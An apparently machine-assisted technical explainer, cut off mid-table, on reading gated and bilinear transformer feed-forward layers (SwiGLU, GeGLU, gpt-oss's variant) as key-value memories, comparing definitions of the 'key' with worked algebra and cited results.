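# Key-value readings of gated and bilinear feed-forward layers

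## What is the key-value reading, and what does a gated layer change?

A transformer is the type of neural network behind most current language models. It processes text as a sequence of tokens (words or pieces of words) and, at each position, produces a score for every token that could come next. The model keeps a running vector for each position, often a few thousand numbers long, which interpretability researchers call the residual stream. Each layer computes something from this vector and adds the result back to it, which researchers describe as "reading from" and "writing to" the stream. After the last layer, the model multiplies the vector by a matrix called the output embedding to get the scores.

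Attention layers carry information from one position to another, while the feed-forward layers that alternate with them process each position separately. Feed-forward layers hold two thirds of a typical transformer's parameters, according to *Transformer Feed-Forward Layers Are Key-Value Memories* (Geva, Schuster and colleagues, 2020). Their share is above 80% in models that use fewer weights for attention, such as LLaMA2-70B, according to *Dependency-Aware Semi-Structured Sparsity of GLU Variants in Large Language Models* (Guo, Kamigaito and Watanabe, 2024).

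A feed-forward layer consists of hidden units, or neurons, often many thousands of them. In the older design, each neuron has one weight vector on the input side and one on the output side, both as long as the residual stream. The neuron takes the dot product of its input-side vector with the residual stream, applies a simple nonlinear function, and adds its output-side vector, scaled by the result, to the stream. Newer models give each neuron two input-side vectors, and most of what follows depends on this change.

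### The ungated layer as a memory

Write x for the residual-stream vector as the layer receives it (models normalise its size first), kᵢ for the input-side vector of neuron i, and vᵢ for its output vector. Leaving out bias terms, which many models lack anyway, the whole layer is

FF(x) = Σᵢ f(kᵢ·x) vᵢ

The function f varies from model to model. The original transformer used ReLU(t) = max(0, t), which passes positive numbers through and turns negative ones into zero. GELU and SiLU, also known as Swish, are smooth curves close to ReLU. They are defined as GELU(t) = t·Φ(t), where Φ is the cumulative distribution function of the standard normal, and SiLU(t) = t·sigmoid(t). Both dip slightly below zero for negative inputs, with minimums of about −0.17 for GELU and −0.28 for SiLU.

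Geva and colleagues noticed that this formula closely resembles a lookup in a neural memory, an earlier device that stores a list of vector pairs, each consisting of a key and a value. A neural memory compares a query with every key, uses a function called softmax to turn the matches into weights that sum to one, and returns the weighted sum of the values. Replacing softmax with f gives the feed-forward layer. So kᵢ is a key, vᵢ is its value, and the coefficient f(kᵢ·x) sets how much of the value goes into the residual stream. The coefficients don't have to sum to one, so any number of them can be large at the same time.

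The resemblance was not news in 2020. *The Dual Form of Neural Networks Revisited* (2022) traces it back to the transformer's own inventors in 2017, and in 2019 Sukhbaatar and colleagues had used it to fold the feed-forward weights into the attention layer as a fixed set of extra keys and values. What Geva and colleagues added was a conjecture about content: each key responds to a particular pattern in the preceding text, and the matching value holds a guess about the token that follows such a pattern. Their illustration is a key that responds to text describing a period of time and ending in "a", with a value that favours the token "while". (Human annotators did find recognisable patterns behind the keys they looked at, in a ReLU model.)

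To see which tokens a value favours, Geva and colleagues multiplied it by the output embedding, as though it were the final residual stream, and looked at which tokens scored highest. This vocabulary projection assumes that a vector written in the middle of the network means the same thing as one at the end, an assumption they call naive. They also pointed out that the coefficient affects how sharply the value favours its top tokens without changing their order. This is true as long as the coefficient is positive, and in a ReLU layer it is always positive or zero.

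The keys and values of a feed-forward layer are weights, so they stay the same for every input once training ends. Attention layers also have "keys" and "values", but the model computes those from each text.

### The GLU family

The gated alternative came from outside the transformer. *Language Modeling with Gated Convolutional Networks* (Dauphin, Fan and colleagues, 2016) describes a convolutional language model, which computes each position from a window of neighbouring words. Each layer computes two linear projections of its input, applies a sigmoid to one of them, and multiplies the two element by element. The paper calls this a gated linear unit, or GLU. The sigmoid half is the gate, and its values, between 0 and 1, control how much of the other half gets through.

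Their reason was that learning signals, which travel backwards through a network during training, shrink at every function with a shallow slope. The gating then common in recurrent networks squashed both halves, so the signal shrank on either path. A GLU keeps one half linear, and the signal passes through that half almost unscaled where the gate is open. In their experiments, GLU models also learned faster and reached a lower perplexity (a measure of prediction error) than models with the older gating.

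Shazeer (2020), in *GLU Variants Improve Transformer*, used gated linear units in the transformer's feed-forward layer and tried several functions in place of the sigmoid. Each neuron has a gate vector g and an up vector u. The dot product of g with x goes through the nonlinearity, the dot product of u with x is left unchanged, and the product of these two results multiplies the neuron's output vector. Removing the nonlinearity gives the bilinear layer, which Dauphin and colleagues had already suggested and credited to Mnih and Hinton (2007).

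The table gives each layer's coefficient, the lowest value the coefficient can take, and the error Shazeer measured at the end of training.

| Layer | Coefficient of one neuron | Lowest possible value | Held-out log-perplexity |
|---|---|---|---|
| ReLU | max(0, k·x) | 0 | 1.677 |
| GELU | GELU(k·x) | about −0.17 | 1.679 |
| SiLU (Swish) | SiLU(k·x) | about −0.28 | 1.683 |
| GLU | sigmoid(g·x) (u·x) | no floor | 1.663 |
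| Bilinear | (g·x) (u·x) | no floor | 1.648 |
| ReGLU | max(0, g·x) (u·x) | no floor | 1.645 |
| SwiGLU | SiLU(g·x) (u·x) | no floor | 1.636 |
| GeGLU | GELU(g·x) (u·x) | no floor | 1.633 |

An ungated layer has two weight matrices and a gated one has three, so at the same width the gated layer would have 50% more weights. To make the comparison fair, Shazeer cut the number of neurons in the gated layers to two thirds. The residual stream in these models had 768 dimensions and the ungated layers had 3,072 neurons, so each ungated layer had 2 × 768 × 3,072 = 4,718,592 weights. A gated layer with 2,048 neurons has the same number, 3 × 768 × 2,048. In general, an ungated layer four times as wide as the residual stream has as many weights as a gated layer 8/3 times as wide. In the key-value reading, the gated layer therefore stores a third fewer values, but each value has two input-side vectors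 instead of one.

Developers have since adjusted the ratio. *Muse Glimmer 30B* (2026), Meta's report on a model for consumer hardware, lists 19,968 neurons for a residual stream of 6,656 dimensions, a ratio of 3. Guo and colleagues note that Google's Gemma-7B uses a ratio of 8.

### What Shazeer found, and did not explain

The models in the table had an encoder and a decoder of twelve layers each and learned to fill in missing stretches of text. Log-perplexity is the average penalty for giving the right token a low probability, so lower is better. The gap of 0.044 between ReLU and GeGLU means a perplexity about 4% lower for the same number of parameters and amount of computation. Shazeer trained each full-length model only once, which would be weak evidence by itself, but four shorter runs of each design gave spreads between 0.003 and 0.010. The gap between ReLU and GeGLU is well above that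 variation, while the difference between GeGLU and SwiGLU is too small to distinguish from it.

Replacing ReLU with a smoother function did not help. The three ungated layers scored within 0.006 of each other, and ReLU was the best of them. Every layer that multiplies two projections beat all three. The bilinear layer, which has no nonlinear function inside, also beat the original sigmoid GLU. Most of the gain seems to come from the multiplication, with the shape of the gate adding some more.

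Results on downstream tasks were less consistent. After fine-tuning, SwiGLU averaged 74.56 on SuperGLUE, a set of language-understanding tests, compared with 72.76 for ReLU. On the older GLUE tests, the bilinear layer did no better than ReLU (83.79 against 83.80), and the sigmoid GLU did slightly worse than ReLU at giving exact answers on the reading test SQuAD. Shazeer's paper ends by attributing the layers' success, "as all else, to divine benevolence," and offers no theory of why gating helps.

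A re-test a year later gave similar results. *Do Transformer Modifications Transfer Across Implementations and Applications?* (2021) compared many proposed changes to the transformer, including several of these layers at 223 million parameters each. The final loss was 1.865 with ReLU, 1.863 with GELU and 1.865 with Swish. It was lower with the gated layers, at 1.834 for GLU, 1.832 for ReGLU and 1.807 for GeGLU.

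SiLU keeps growing as its input grows. More recently, Ge, Yang and Nie (2026), in *Is SwiGLU's Open Positive Tail Necessary?*, tested whether this matters by training small models with a gate that closes off this tail. At 9 and 30 million parameters, with three random seeds, the loss stayed within about 0.1% of SwiGLU's. But SwiGLU models that had already been trained were sensitive to having the tail suppressed. They suggest that a model adapts to whatever gate it has during training. These models are tiny by current standards, so the result is weak evidence about large ones, but it is a reason to be careful about assuming that SiLU's exact curve serves a deep purpose.

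### Which models have gated layers

Most models with a public architecture use gated feed-forward layers. *Prox* (2026), a paper on speeding up feed-forward layers, describes ReLU and GELU layers as largely superseded, most often by SwiGLU. Raschka's survey *The Big LLM Architecture Comparison* (2025), which runs up to April 2026, shows the same pattern. Alibaba uses SwiGLU throughout the Qwen3 series (*Qwen3 Technical Report*, 2025), and Cohere uses it in its enterprise model (*Command A*, 2025). *ArchSpace* (2026) takes it as the baseline for its Qwen3.5 and OLMo 3 configurations. Google's Gemma models use GeGLU.

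Many large models now split the feed-forward layer into smaller feed-forward layers called "experts", and a routing network selects a few of them for each token. The experts are usually gated too. DeepSeek's models and OpenAI's open-weight models both use SwiGLU experts (*DeepSeek-V4*, 2026; *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card*, 2025).

NVIDIA is the notable exception. *Nemotron 3 Nano* (2025) reports experts with squared ReLU, f(t) = max(0, t)². The company's newer models start from the Nemotron 3 weights, and *Nemotron 3.5 Super and Lightning* (2026) mentions an up matrix and a down matrix for the experts but no gate matrix. For such a model, the formula with one key per neuron applies unchanged, and the coefficient is never negative.

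### The SwiGLU layer, neuron by neuron

Written in the same form as before, with dᵢ for the output vector of neuron i, a SwiGLU layer computes

FF(x) = Σᵢ SiLU(gᵢ·x) (uᵢ·x) dᵢ

The value half of the reading still holds for a gated layer, because the output is still a sum of fixed vectors dᵢ, one per neuron, each scaled by a coefficient that depends on the input. A researcher can still switch off a single neuron by setting its coefficient to zero, or run dᵢ through the vocabulary projection. On this basis, *Transformer Key-Value Memories Are Nearly as Interpretable as Sparse Autoencoders* (Ye, Suzuki and colleagues, 2025) applies the key-value formula to Llama and Gemma models, changing only the coefficient.

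The key half of the reading carries over less well. In an ungated layer, the coefficient depends only on k·x, so two inputs with the same k·x get the same coefficient however else they differ. This is why k can be called the key. In a SwiGLU layer, the coefficient depends on two numbers, g·x and u·x. No choice of f avoids this, because the product of two projections falls outside the class of layers that apply a function to one projection at a time. That point matters in *Cryptanalytic Extraction of Isolated Bias-Free GLU Feed-Forward Blocks by Antipodal Separation* (2026), which is about recovering a layer's weights from its outputs. The key could be g, u, or the pair, and researchers have not settled on which.

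The sign of the coefficient changes as well. SiLU on its own never goes below −0.28, but here u·x multiplies it, and u·x can be any size and either sign. Some round numbers:

| g·x | u·x | SiLU(g·x) | Coefficient |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 2 | 2.86 | 5.72 |
| 3 | −2 | 2.86 | −5.72 |
| −1 | 2 | −0.27 | −0.54 |
| −1 | −2 | −0.27 | 0.54 |

In the second row, the gate is wide open and the neuron subtracts its value vector as strongly as it adds it in the first. In *Understanding Gated Neurons in Transformers from Their Input-Output Functionality*, Gerstner and Schütze (2025) list as a basic property of gated neurons that the same neuron can add or subtract this vector depending on context. For this reason, their later tool for browsing neurons, *GLUScope* (Gerstner and Schütze, 2026), sorts example texts by all four sign combinations.

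The remark about token order therefore no longer holds. If "while" ranks first in a value vector's vocabulary projection, the neuron raises "while" more than any other token when its coefficient is positive, and lowers it the most when the coefficient is negative. One can no longer tell from the projection alone which of the two the neuron does. Gerstner and Schütze also point out that the sign of d is partly a matter of convention, because reversing both u and d introduces two minus signs that cancel, leaving the layer's output unchanged. A list of tokens that d "promotes" therefore means little until one knows which way u points.

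Real models depart from the formula in small ways. In a layer with experts, the router multiplies each selected expert's output by a weight, which scales every coefficient in that expert. In the gpt-oss models, this weight comes from a softmax, so it is positive and does not change any coefficient's sign. When training V4, DeepSeek kept u·x between −10 and 10 and capped the gate part at 10, because outliers had been destabilising the run. These limits kept every coefficient between −100 and 100. The *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* also mentions clamping, along with a residual connection inside the SwiGLU, and calls the implementation unconventional.

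The key-value reading needs a more serious correction for Gemma-2, which normalises the sum of scaled value vectors before adding it to the residual stream. The normalisation divides the whole sum by its own size and then rescales each coordinate by a fixed learned amount. Each neuron still contributes along a fixed direction, but that direction is d with its coordinates rescaled, and the size of the contribution also depends on the activations of all the other neurons. In *The Anatomy of a Truth Direction* (2026), taking the layer's raw output as its contribution gave a median relative error of 0.94, while reading the output after the normalisation reduced the error to less than one part in ten million.

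### Names for the three weight vectors

Papers use the same formula but mostly different notation. Even for ungated layers, Geva and colleagues store both keys and values as rows of their matrices, while *Rethinking Associative Memory Mechanism in Induction Head* (2024), which writes the layer as W₂ ReLU(W₁x), has the keys as rows of the first matrix and the values as columns of the second. These conventions differ only by a transpose of the value matrix. For gated layers, papers also swap which letters refer to which matrices.

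| Source | Inside the nonlinearity | Linear | Output |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dauphin and colleagues | V | W | none |
| Shazeer | W | V | W₂ |
| Guo and colleagues | W⁽¹⁾, Gate-Proj | W⁽²⁾, Up-Proj | W⁽³⁾, Down-Proj |
| *Muse Glimmer 30B* | W₁, gate | W₂, up | W₃, down |
| Ye and colleagues | W_K | W_G, "gating matrix" | W_V |
| Gerstner and Schütze | w_gate | w_in | w_out |

W₂ is the output matrix in Shazeer's paper and the up matrix in Meta's report. Ye and colleagues' notation is the easiest to misread, because they call the projection that does not pass through the nonlinearity the "gating matrix" and use the letter K, for key, for the one that does. A reader who takes "gate" in the usual sense will swap the two halves of every neuron. TransformerLens, a software library that many interpretability researchers use to record activations, labels g·x "hook_pre", u·x "hook_pre_linear" and the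 finished coefficient "hook_post".

From here on, g is the gate vector, which is applied inside the nonlinearity, and g·x is the gate pre-activation. The gate counts as closed when g·x is zero or below. The up vector u is applied linearly, d is the value vector, and the coefficient is the full number that multiplies d. "Key" has no fixed meaning for a gated neuron, so each use of the word needs a note on whose definition applies.

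## When two vectors read the input, which one is the key?

The word "key" is convenient in an ungated layer because one vector has three properties. It is part of the weights, it alone determines how the neuron responds to an input, and a strong match with it always adds the value with the same sign. No part of a SwiGLU neuron has all three properties, so any definition of the key must give up at least one, and the disagreement is about which to give up.

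### Five ways to group one product

A SwiGLU neuron adds SiLU(g·x)(u·x)d to the residual stream. This is a product of two numbers and a vector, so grouping the factors differently doesn't change the result. In the earlier example, g·x = 3 and u·x = −2, so the neuron contributes −5.72d. The table shows five ways to split this contribution.

| What counts as the key | Match | What the match multiplies |
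|---|---|---|
| The whole coefficient | −5.72 | d |
| The gate vector g | 2.86 | −2d, which is (u·x)d |
| The up vector u | −2 | 2.86d, which is d scaled by the gate |
| g and u as a pair | 2.86 and −2 | d |
| The matrix guᵀ | −6 | 0.953d, where 0.953 is sigmoid(3) |

Each row multiplies out to −5.72d, the last because SiLU(t) = t·sigmoid(t). Measuring the layer's output therefore can't refute any of these definitions. The definitions can still differ in how well they describe a trained neuron, for example in whether the texts that produce a strong match have anything in common.

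Liu, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Training-free Truthfulness Detection via Sparse MLP Value Vectors*, call the whole coefficient the key. They wanted to find neurons whose coefficients track whether a statement is true, and one number per value vector is convenient for that. They gave four chat models multiple-choice questions, each paired with one candidate answer at a time, and recorded every neuron's coefficient at the last token. For each neuron, they counted how often the correct answer produced the highest coefficient and how often it produced the lowest. Most neurons did about as well as guessing, but a few did far better. On a science quiz with eight options per question, where guessing gets 12.5%, the paper reports an accuracy of 35%.

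This definition gives up the key as something stored. A coefficient exists only while the model is processing a text, so in the vocabulary of the ungated layer it is the match and not the key. It also merges two measurements into one. A neuron with g·x = 3 and u·x = 2 has a coefficient of about 5.7, and so does one with g·x = 2 and u·x = 3.25. Liu and colleagues ran into a puzzle where the separate numbers might have helped. Within a single question, their best neuron on a test of physical common sense consistently ranked the true answer above the false one, but the range of its coefficients shifted from question to question, so no single threshold separated true from false. Perhaps one projection responded to the question and the other to the answer. The coefficient alone can't settle that. (Model-editing papers use "key" in a related sense, for the vector of all the coefficients in a layer.)

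Ye and colleagues use the letter K for the gate vector, which suggests that it is the key, but the activation they score is the full coefficient, which also depends on u·x. If g is the key, the match SiLU(g·x) behaves exactly as in an ungated SiLU layer, but the value changes with the input. The value always lies along d, and u·x sets its length and sign. Since (u·x)d is the matrix duᵀ applied to x, one can also say that the key retrieves a rank-one linear map instead of a vector. The map reads the input along u and writes the result along d.

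Some engineering documents use names that suit this view. The *SwiGLU* definition in ONNX, a standard format for exchanging models, labels the up branch the "linear (value) input". Kim (2026) calls it the value path in *Same Function, Different Trajectory*. Neither source is about memories, so the names are weak evidence.

Treating u as the key and the gate as a switch suits the original GLU best, because its sigmoid gate can only scale a linear projection by a factor between 0 and 1. Gerstner and Schütze write u as w_in, the same symbol they use for the single input-side vector of a ReLU neuron, although they don't claim that it is the key. The switch description fits SwiGLU poorly because SiLU has no upper limit. At g·x = 10, the gate multiplies the linear projection by about ten, more like an amplifier. A linear match is also odd because the neuron can subtract d as strongly as it adds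 it, so the key would stand for both a pattern and its opposite.

Gerstner and Schütze describe a gated neuron as detecting two directions, which makes g and u a pair of keys. They found many neurons in which g and u are nearly orthogonal and yet seem to represent the same concept, and they call this "double checking". This could be useful because an input might resemble a concept in one respect by accident, and a second, independent comparison would catch many such cases. Reading g and u as a pair accounts for both stored vectors but no longer gives a single match. The neuron can also respond strongly when one key doesn't match. In the worked example, u·x is negative, and the neuron still responds strongly, with the opposite sign.

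The matrix definition comes from plain algebra, and it works perfectly in a bilinear layer. There the coefficient is

(g·x)(u·x) = xᵀ(guᵀ)x

where guᵀ is the matrix whose entry in row i and column j is gᵢuⱼ. Mathematicians call such a matrix rank-one. To compute the match, multiply every entry by the corresponding product xᵢxⱼ and add everything up. This is an ordinary dot product, except that the query is the table of all pairwise products of the input's coordinates, and x itself no longer appears alone. A bilinear layer is therefore a key-value memory in the strict sense, with one key, one match and one fixed value per neuron. Because xᵢxⱼ equals xⱼxᵢ, only the symmetric part of the matrix, (guᵀ + ugᵀ)/2, affects the result.

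In a SwiGLU layer, the coefficient is the match given by the matrix, (g·x)(u·x), multiplied by sigmoid(g·x). This extra factor depends on g but not u, so g has to be specified separately from the matrix. For example, three inputs for which g·x and u·x are 3 and 2, 2 and 3, and −3 and −2 all have a match of 6, but their coefficients are 5.72, 5.28 and 0.28.

### Changes to the weights that no input can reveal

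Different weights can compute the same function. If a claim about a neuron's key is true for one such set of weights and false for another, it describes the choice of weights rather than the function. The following changes to a single neuron test for this. In each row, c is any positive number, and "same" means that the neuron's contribution stays the same for every input.

| Change | Bilinear | ReGLU | SwiGLU and GeGLU |
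|---|---|---|---|
| Reverse u and d | same | same | same |
| Multiply u by c, divide d by c | same | same | same |
| Multiply g by c, divide d by c | same | same | different |
| Reverse g and d | same | different | different |
| Swap g and u | same | different | different |

The second row matters for measurement. Kim lists it as an exact symmetry of SwiGLU, with one factor for the whole up matrix, but the same algebra works for each neuron separately. Doubling u and halving d changes a coefficient of 5.72 to 11.43 but leaves the vector added to the residual stream unchanged. A large coefficient is therefore hard to interpret without knowing the length of d. Ye and colleagues tested a version of their method that corrects for this by multiplying each coefficient by the length of its value vector. The correction hardly mattered in their probing test, which trains simple classifiers on a few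 neurons. In a middle layer of Llama-3.1-8B, accuracy was 0.876 with and without it. However, a trained classifier can compensate for differences in scale, so this is not a strong test of whether raw coefficients are comparable.

As Kim points out, GELU(ct) is not c·GELU(t), so lengthening the key and shortening the value in an ungated GELU layer changes the function. The same is true of SiLU. In a SwiGLU neuron, this constraint applies to the gate vector g. A longer g makes the bend around zero sharper, and no adjustment to u or d can undo that for every input.

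How the scale is divided does affect training. When a matrix is c times larger, its gradient is c times smaller. Adam, the standard training algorithm, largely ignores the size of gradients, so it takes steps of the same size for both matrices, which are too small for the enlarged one and too large for the shrunken one. Kim interrupted the training of a 124-million-parameter model, rescaled the pairs of matrices (including those in attention) with barely any change in the loss, and let training continue. The final perplexity was 3.78 points worse than in an unedited run, and periodically restoring the balance removed nearly all of that difference. So the relative lengths of u and d in a released model don't affect what a neuron does, though they may reflect how training went.

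Reversing u and d has a more awkward effect on the whole-coefficient definition, because it reverses the sign of all the neuron's coefficients. A neuron that gives its highest coefficient to true answers becomes one that gives them its lowest, although the model behaves identically. Liu and colleagues found that these two groups of neurons are spread over the layers in very similar ways, as one would expect if the sign of a trained coefficient depended partly on the random starting weights. The same ambiguity affects the method of Ye and colleagues, which associates a neuron with the texts on which its coefficient is positive. If the two vectors were reversed, the neuron would be associated with the texts that the method had left out.

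The arbitrary sign of u also limits what one can say about it. "This neuron's up vector detects French text" is incomplete, because an equivalent neuron has an up vector pointing the other way. "When the gate is open, this neuron adds d to French text and subtracts it from the rest" is true of both, provided d changes sign along with u. Neither the reversal nor the rescaling affects the matrix duᵀ, so the well-defined parts of a SwiGLU neuron are the gate vector g and the map duᵀ. This is only a modest argument for the grouping with g as the key and an input-dependent value, because a person may not be able to interpret a well-defined quantity.

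### Why the gate has its own role

In a bilinear layer, someone could swap the gate and up matrices and the model would not change. Calling one of them the gate is only a habit of notation there. A nonlinearity on one side ends this. Writing a for g·x and b for u·x, a SwiGLU neuron has the coefficient

SiLU(a)·b = ab·sigmoid(a)

and after a swap it has ab·sigmoid(b). The two agree if a and b are equal or if one of them is zero, and otherwise they differ by the ratio of the two sigmoids.

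When a and b are both clearly positive, the ratio is close to one and a swap changes the coefficient little. With a = 3 and b = 2, it drops from 5.72 to 5.28. When the signs differ, a swap changes it much more. With a = 3 and b = −2, it goes from −5.72 to −0.72, because the swapped neuron has a closed gate. The sign of g·x therefore largely determines whether the neuron can make a big contribution, and when the gate is open, the sign of u·x determines whether the neuron adds or subtracts d.

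This makes "key" a better name for g than for u, if a key's main purpose is to determine when a neuron is silent. But the neuron is also silent when u·x = 0, however far the gate is open. And unlike a strict switch, a closed SiLU gate still lets a little through, with its sign reversed.

### The +1 in gpt-oss

OpenAI's gpt-oss models have a feed-forward unit that fits the gate-as-key definition much better than standard SwiGLU does. The unit matters a great deal in these models, since feed-forward layers hold 98% of the larger one's 117 billion parameters. The model card from OpenAI gives no formula for it. The code distributed with a compressed copy of the smaller model, *gpt-oss-20b-int4-g64-AutoRound / modeling_gpt_oss.py*, spells out the steps in commented-out lines, and Costello and Hsu (2025), in *What’s actually different about GPT-OSS?*, describe the same ingredients and mention the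 constants 1.702 and 7. Put together, the calculation for one neuron is:

a = g·x + b₁, with anything above 7 cut to 7

b = u·x + b₂, kept between −7 and 7

coefficient = a·sigmoid(1.702a)·(b + 1)

Here b₁ and b₂ are learned bias terms. The factor 1.702 makes the gate's curve steeper around zero and raises its lowest point from −0.28 to about −0.16, so the curve nearly matches GELU. Despite its name, the unit is therefore closer to GeGLU. The gate needs no lower limit because the sigmoid already flattens the curve for negative inputs. After the addition, the up branch lies between −6 and 8, so every coefficient is between −42 and 56.

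The +1 matters most for the key-value reading. Write φ for the gate's curve, and leave out the biases and the clipping. The neuron's contribution then splits into two terms:

φ(g·x)(u·x + 1)d = φ(g·x)d + φ(g·x)(u·x)d

The first term is an ungated neuron, with g as its key and d as its fixed value. The second is the usual gated product, which corrects the first. If u·x is 0.3, the neuron writes 30% more than the first term alone would, and if u·x is −0.3, it writes 30% less. When the gate is open, the neuron subtracts d only if u·x is below −1. A standard SwiGLU neuron, by comparison, writes nothing when u·x is 0. The +1 is presumably the residual connection that the model card mentions, since it lets the gate's output bypass the multiplication by u·x.

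The bias b₂ could supply the extra 1 by itself, so apart from shifting the clipping range, the +1 adds nothing to what the layer can compute. It does change where training starts. With biases and up projections near zero, every neuron begins as roughly an ungated memory and has to learn its dependence on u. The +1 also gives d a preferred sign. Flipping the signs of both u and d now changes the output unless b₂ changes as well, and even then the lopsided clipping range gives different results for extreme inputs. For neurons whose u·x mostly stays above −1, a vocabulary projection of d regains the meaning it has in an ungated layer. How many neurons in gpt-oss behave this way depends on the trained weights and can't be determined from the formula alone.

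Costello and Hsu tested whether a model would learn the +1 in training. They trained a 0.6-billion-parameter model with the Qwen3 architecture and made OpenAI's constants learnable, separately for each layer. The added constant ended near 0.1 in the first layer and slightly above 1 in the last, with most layers around 0.55. The model did slightly worse than with plain SwiGLU when OpenAI's values were fixed in every layer, but better when the values were learned, reaching the same loss in perhaps 20% less time, by their estimate.

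These numbers come from a company blog post about very small models, and it is hard to tell from them which vector is the key because the post doesn't report the typical size of u·x. An added 0.55 makes a neuron mostly a memory if u·x is usually around 0.1, but barely changes it if u·x is usually around 5. The post does suggest that a single constant for all layers is a compromise, and that layers near the output may weight the plain memory term more heavily than early ones do.

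Microsoft's Phi-3-small used this form before OpenAI did. A forum post by brwang, *custom GEGLU implementation*, quotes Phi-3-small code with the same one-sided clipping of the gate and the same +1, and asks why the +1 is there. More recent code for MiniMax M3, in the documentation of vLLM (a program for running language models), has an adjustable constant in place of the 1.

### What would tell the definitions apart

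The split in gpt-oss suggests a test for ordinary SwiGLU neurons as well. Record u·x for one neuron over many texts, keep only the tokens where its gate is open, and let m be the average. The neuron's contribution is then

SiLU(g·x)·m·d + SiLU(g·x)·(u·x − m)·d

which has the same form, with m in place of the 1. If m is far from zero compared with the spread of u·x around it, the neuron is close to an ordinary memory with key g and fixed value md. It has found its own +1. If m is close to zero, the neuron adds d about as much as it subtracts it, and a fixed value misdescribes it. The test gives the same answer whichever way u and d happen to point, because reversing them reverses m too.

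One could check the result by replacing u·x with m wherever the gate is open and measuring how much worse the model predicts text. A small decline would favour g as the key. To test the up vector, one could instead replace every open gate's output with its average and leave u·x alone. If that does little harm, the gate is a switch. If both replacements hurt prediction, the neuron depends on the combination, and the pair is the better description. The matrix guᵀ would be an adequate key only if dropping the factor sigmoid(g·x) did little damage, which seems unlikely for a neuron whose gate is often closed. These tests are imperfect because averaging may give later layers inputs that never occurred in training, and some of the damage would come from that alone.

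Geva and colleagues asked people to look for patterns in the texts that matched a key most strongly. For a gated neuron, similar evidence could come from separate lists of texts ranked by g·x, u·x and the full coefficient. If g is the key, its list should show a pattern about as clear as the coefficient's. If the gate is a switch, g's list should be broad, such as all the places where a verb could come next, and the specific pattern should appear in u's list. Both ends of u's list have to be checked, since the sign of u is arbitrary. If the two vectors double-check the same concept, it should appear in both of their lists. If the neuron detects a conjunction of two different conditions, only the coefficient's list should show a clear pattern.

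Looking at the weights is an easier way to get a hint about which vector is the key. Gerstner and Schütze sort neurons by the angles between g, u and d, and two of their classes resemble two of the definitions, although they don't present them that way. In a "conditional enrichment" neuron, u and d point in nearly the same direction and g is orthogonal to both. In their example, u and d align with the prediction "review" and g aligns with the expectation of a verb. When a verb is expected, the neuron strengthens whichever is already present, "review" or its opposite, so u acts as the key and g as the switch. In a "proportional change" neuron, g and d align with "review" and u aligns with the expectation of a verb. When "review" is present, the neuron adds more of it if a verb is expected and removes some if not, so g looks like the key and u sets the value.

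Since both kinds are possible within one layer, the best definition may differ from neuron to neuron. The angles also can't sort neurons whose d is orthogonal to both g and u, which Gerstner and Schütze call "orthogonal output" neurons. For these, only running the model on text can help decide which input vector to call the key.

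## What pattern does a product of two projections match?

A gated neuron's coefficient depends on x only through g·x and u·x, however many dimensions the residual stream has. So whichever vector we call the key, the pattern the neuron matches is a region of the plane containing g and u, and a two-dimensional example can show all of it.

### Half-spaces and quadrants

A ReLU neuron without a bias term fires when k·x is positive. These inputs fill the half of the space on one side of a flat boundary through the origin. A gated neuron has two such boundaries, one perpendicular to g and one perpendicular to u, which divide the space into four regions.

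Let g = (1, 0) and u = (0, 1), so g·x is the first coordinate of x and u·x is the second. The table gives the coefficient for one input from each region.

| x | SwiGLU | ReGLU | Bilinear |
|---|---|---|---|
| (2, 1) | 1.76 | 2 | 2 |
| (2, −1) | −1.76 | −2 | −2 |
| (−2, 1) | −0.24 | 0 | −2 |
| (−2, −1) | 0.24 | 0 | 2 |

The SwiGLU numbers come from SiLU(2) = 2 × 0.881 = 1.76 and SiLU(−2) = −2 × 0.119 = −0.24, each multiplied by 1 or −1. The three neurons behave much alike when g·x is positive. When it is negative, ReGLU gives exactly zero and SwiGLU gives a small value. The bilinear neuron applies no activation function to g·x, so it gives the same output for (−2, −1) as for (2, 1).

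The fraction of the space that gives a strong positive response depends on the angle θ between g and u. If inputs point in every direction equally often, both projections are positive for (180° − θ)/360° of them, which is a quarter when the vectors are at right angles, as here, and half when they are parallel.

The SwiGLU coefficients for (2, 1) and (−2, −1) add up to 2, which is the bilinear coefficient. This is no accident. Since sigmoid(t) + sigmoid(−t) = 1, a SwiGLU neuron's coefficients at x and −x always add up to (g·x)(u·x). The average of a whole SwiGLU layer's outputs at x and −x is therefore exactly half the output of a bilinear layer with the same weights, a fact that *Cryptanalytic Extraction of Isolated Bias-Free GLU Feed-Forward Blocks by Antipodal Separation* exploits to recover hidden weights. Writing a for g·x and b for u·x, the split is

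SiLU(a)·b = ½ab + ½ab·tanh(a/2)

When x becomes −x, the first term, which is half a bilinear neuron, stays the same and the second changes sign. For (2, 1) the terms are 1 and 0.76, which add up to 1.76. For (−2, −1) they are 1 and −0.76, which add up to 0.24. The gate works because the second term reinforces the first on one side and nearly cancels it on the other.

### A difference of two squares

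The bilinear part has a second form that shows more clearly what it matches. Expanding (a + b)² gives a² + 2ab + b², and expanding (a − b)² gives a² − 2ab + b². Subtracting the second from the first leaves 4ab, so

(g·x)(u·x) = ¼[((g+u)·x)² − ((g−u)·x)²]

A bilinear neuron thus measures how much more strongly the input lies along g + u than along g − u, ignoring the sign of each projection. For x = (2, 1), the two projections are 3 and 1, so the neuron's value is (9 − 1)/4 = 2.

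One flaw in this form is that doubling g and halving u changes both g + u and g − u, although a bilinear neuron's coefficient stays the same. Eigenvectors avoid the problem. An eigenvector of a matrix is a direction that the matrix only stretches or reverses, and its eigenvalue is the stretching factor. The matrix to use is the symmetrised one, S = (guᵀ + ugᵀ)/2, which sends any vector v to ½[(u·v)g + (g·v)u]. If v is orthogonal to both g and u, the result is zero. For the rest, write ĝ and û for g and u rescaled to length one, and try v = ĝ + û. Then (u·v)g equals (g·u + |g||u|)ĝ and (g·v)u equals (g·u + |g||u|)û, so

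S(ĝ + û) = ½(g·u + |g||u|)(ĝ + û)

The same steps with a minus sign show that ĝ − û is the other eigenvector. The two eigenvalues are

λ = (g·u ± |g||u|)/2

*Preserving Bilinear Weight Spectra with a Signed and Shrunk Quadratic Activation Function* (2025) shows that, in general, a bilinear output is a sum of squared projections on the eigenvectors, each multiplied by its eigenvalue. For a single neuron, only two terms are nonzero, one that can only raise the coefficient and one that can only lower it. The angle between g and u determines the relative sizes of their eigenvalues, which the table gives as multiples of |g||u|.

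| Angle between g and u | Positive eigenvalue | Negative eigenvalue | Share of directions with both projections positive |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0° (parallel) | 1 | 0 | 1/2 |
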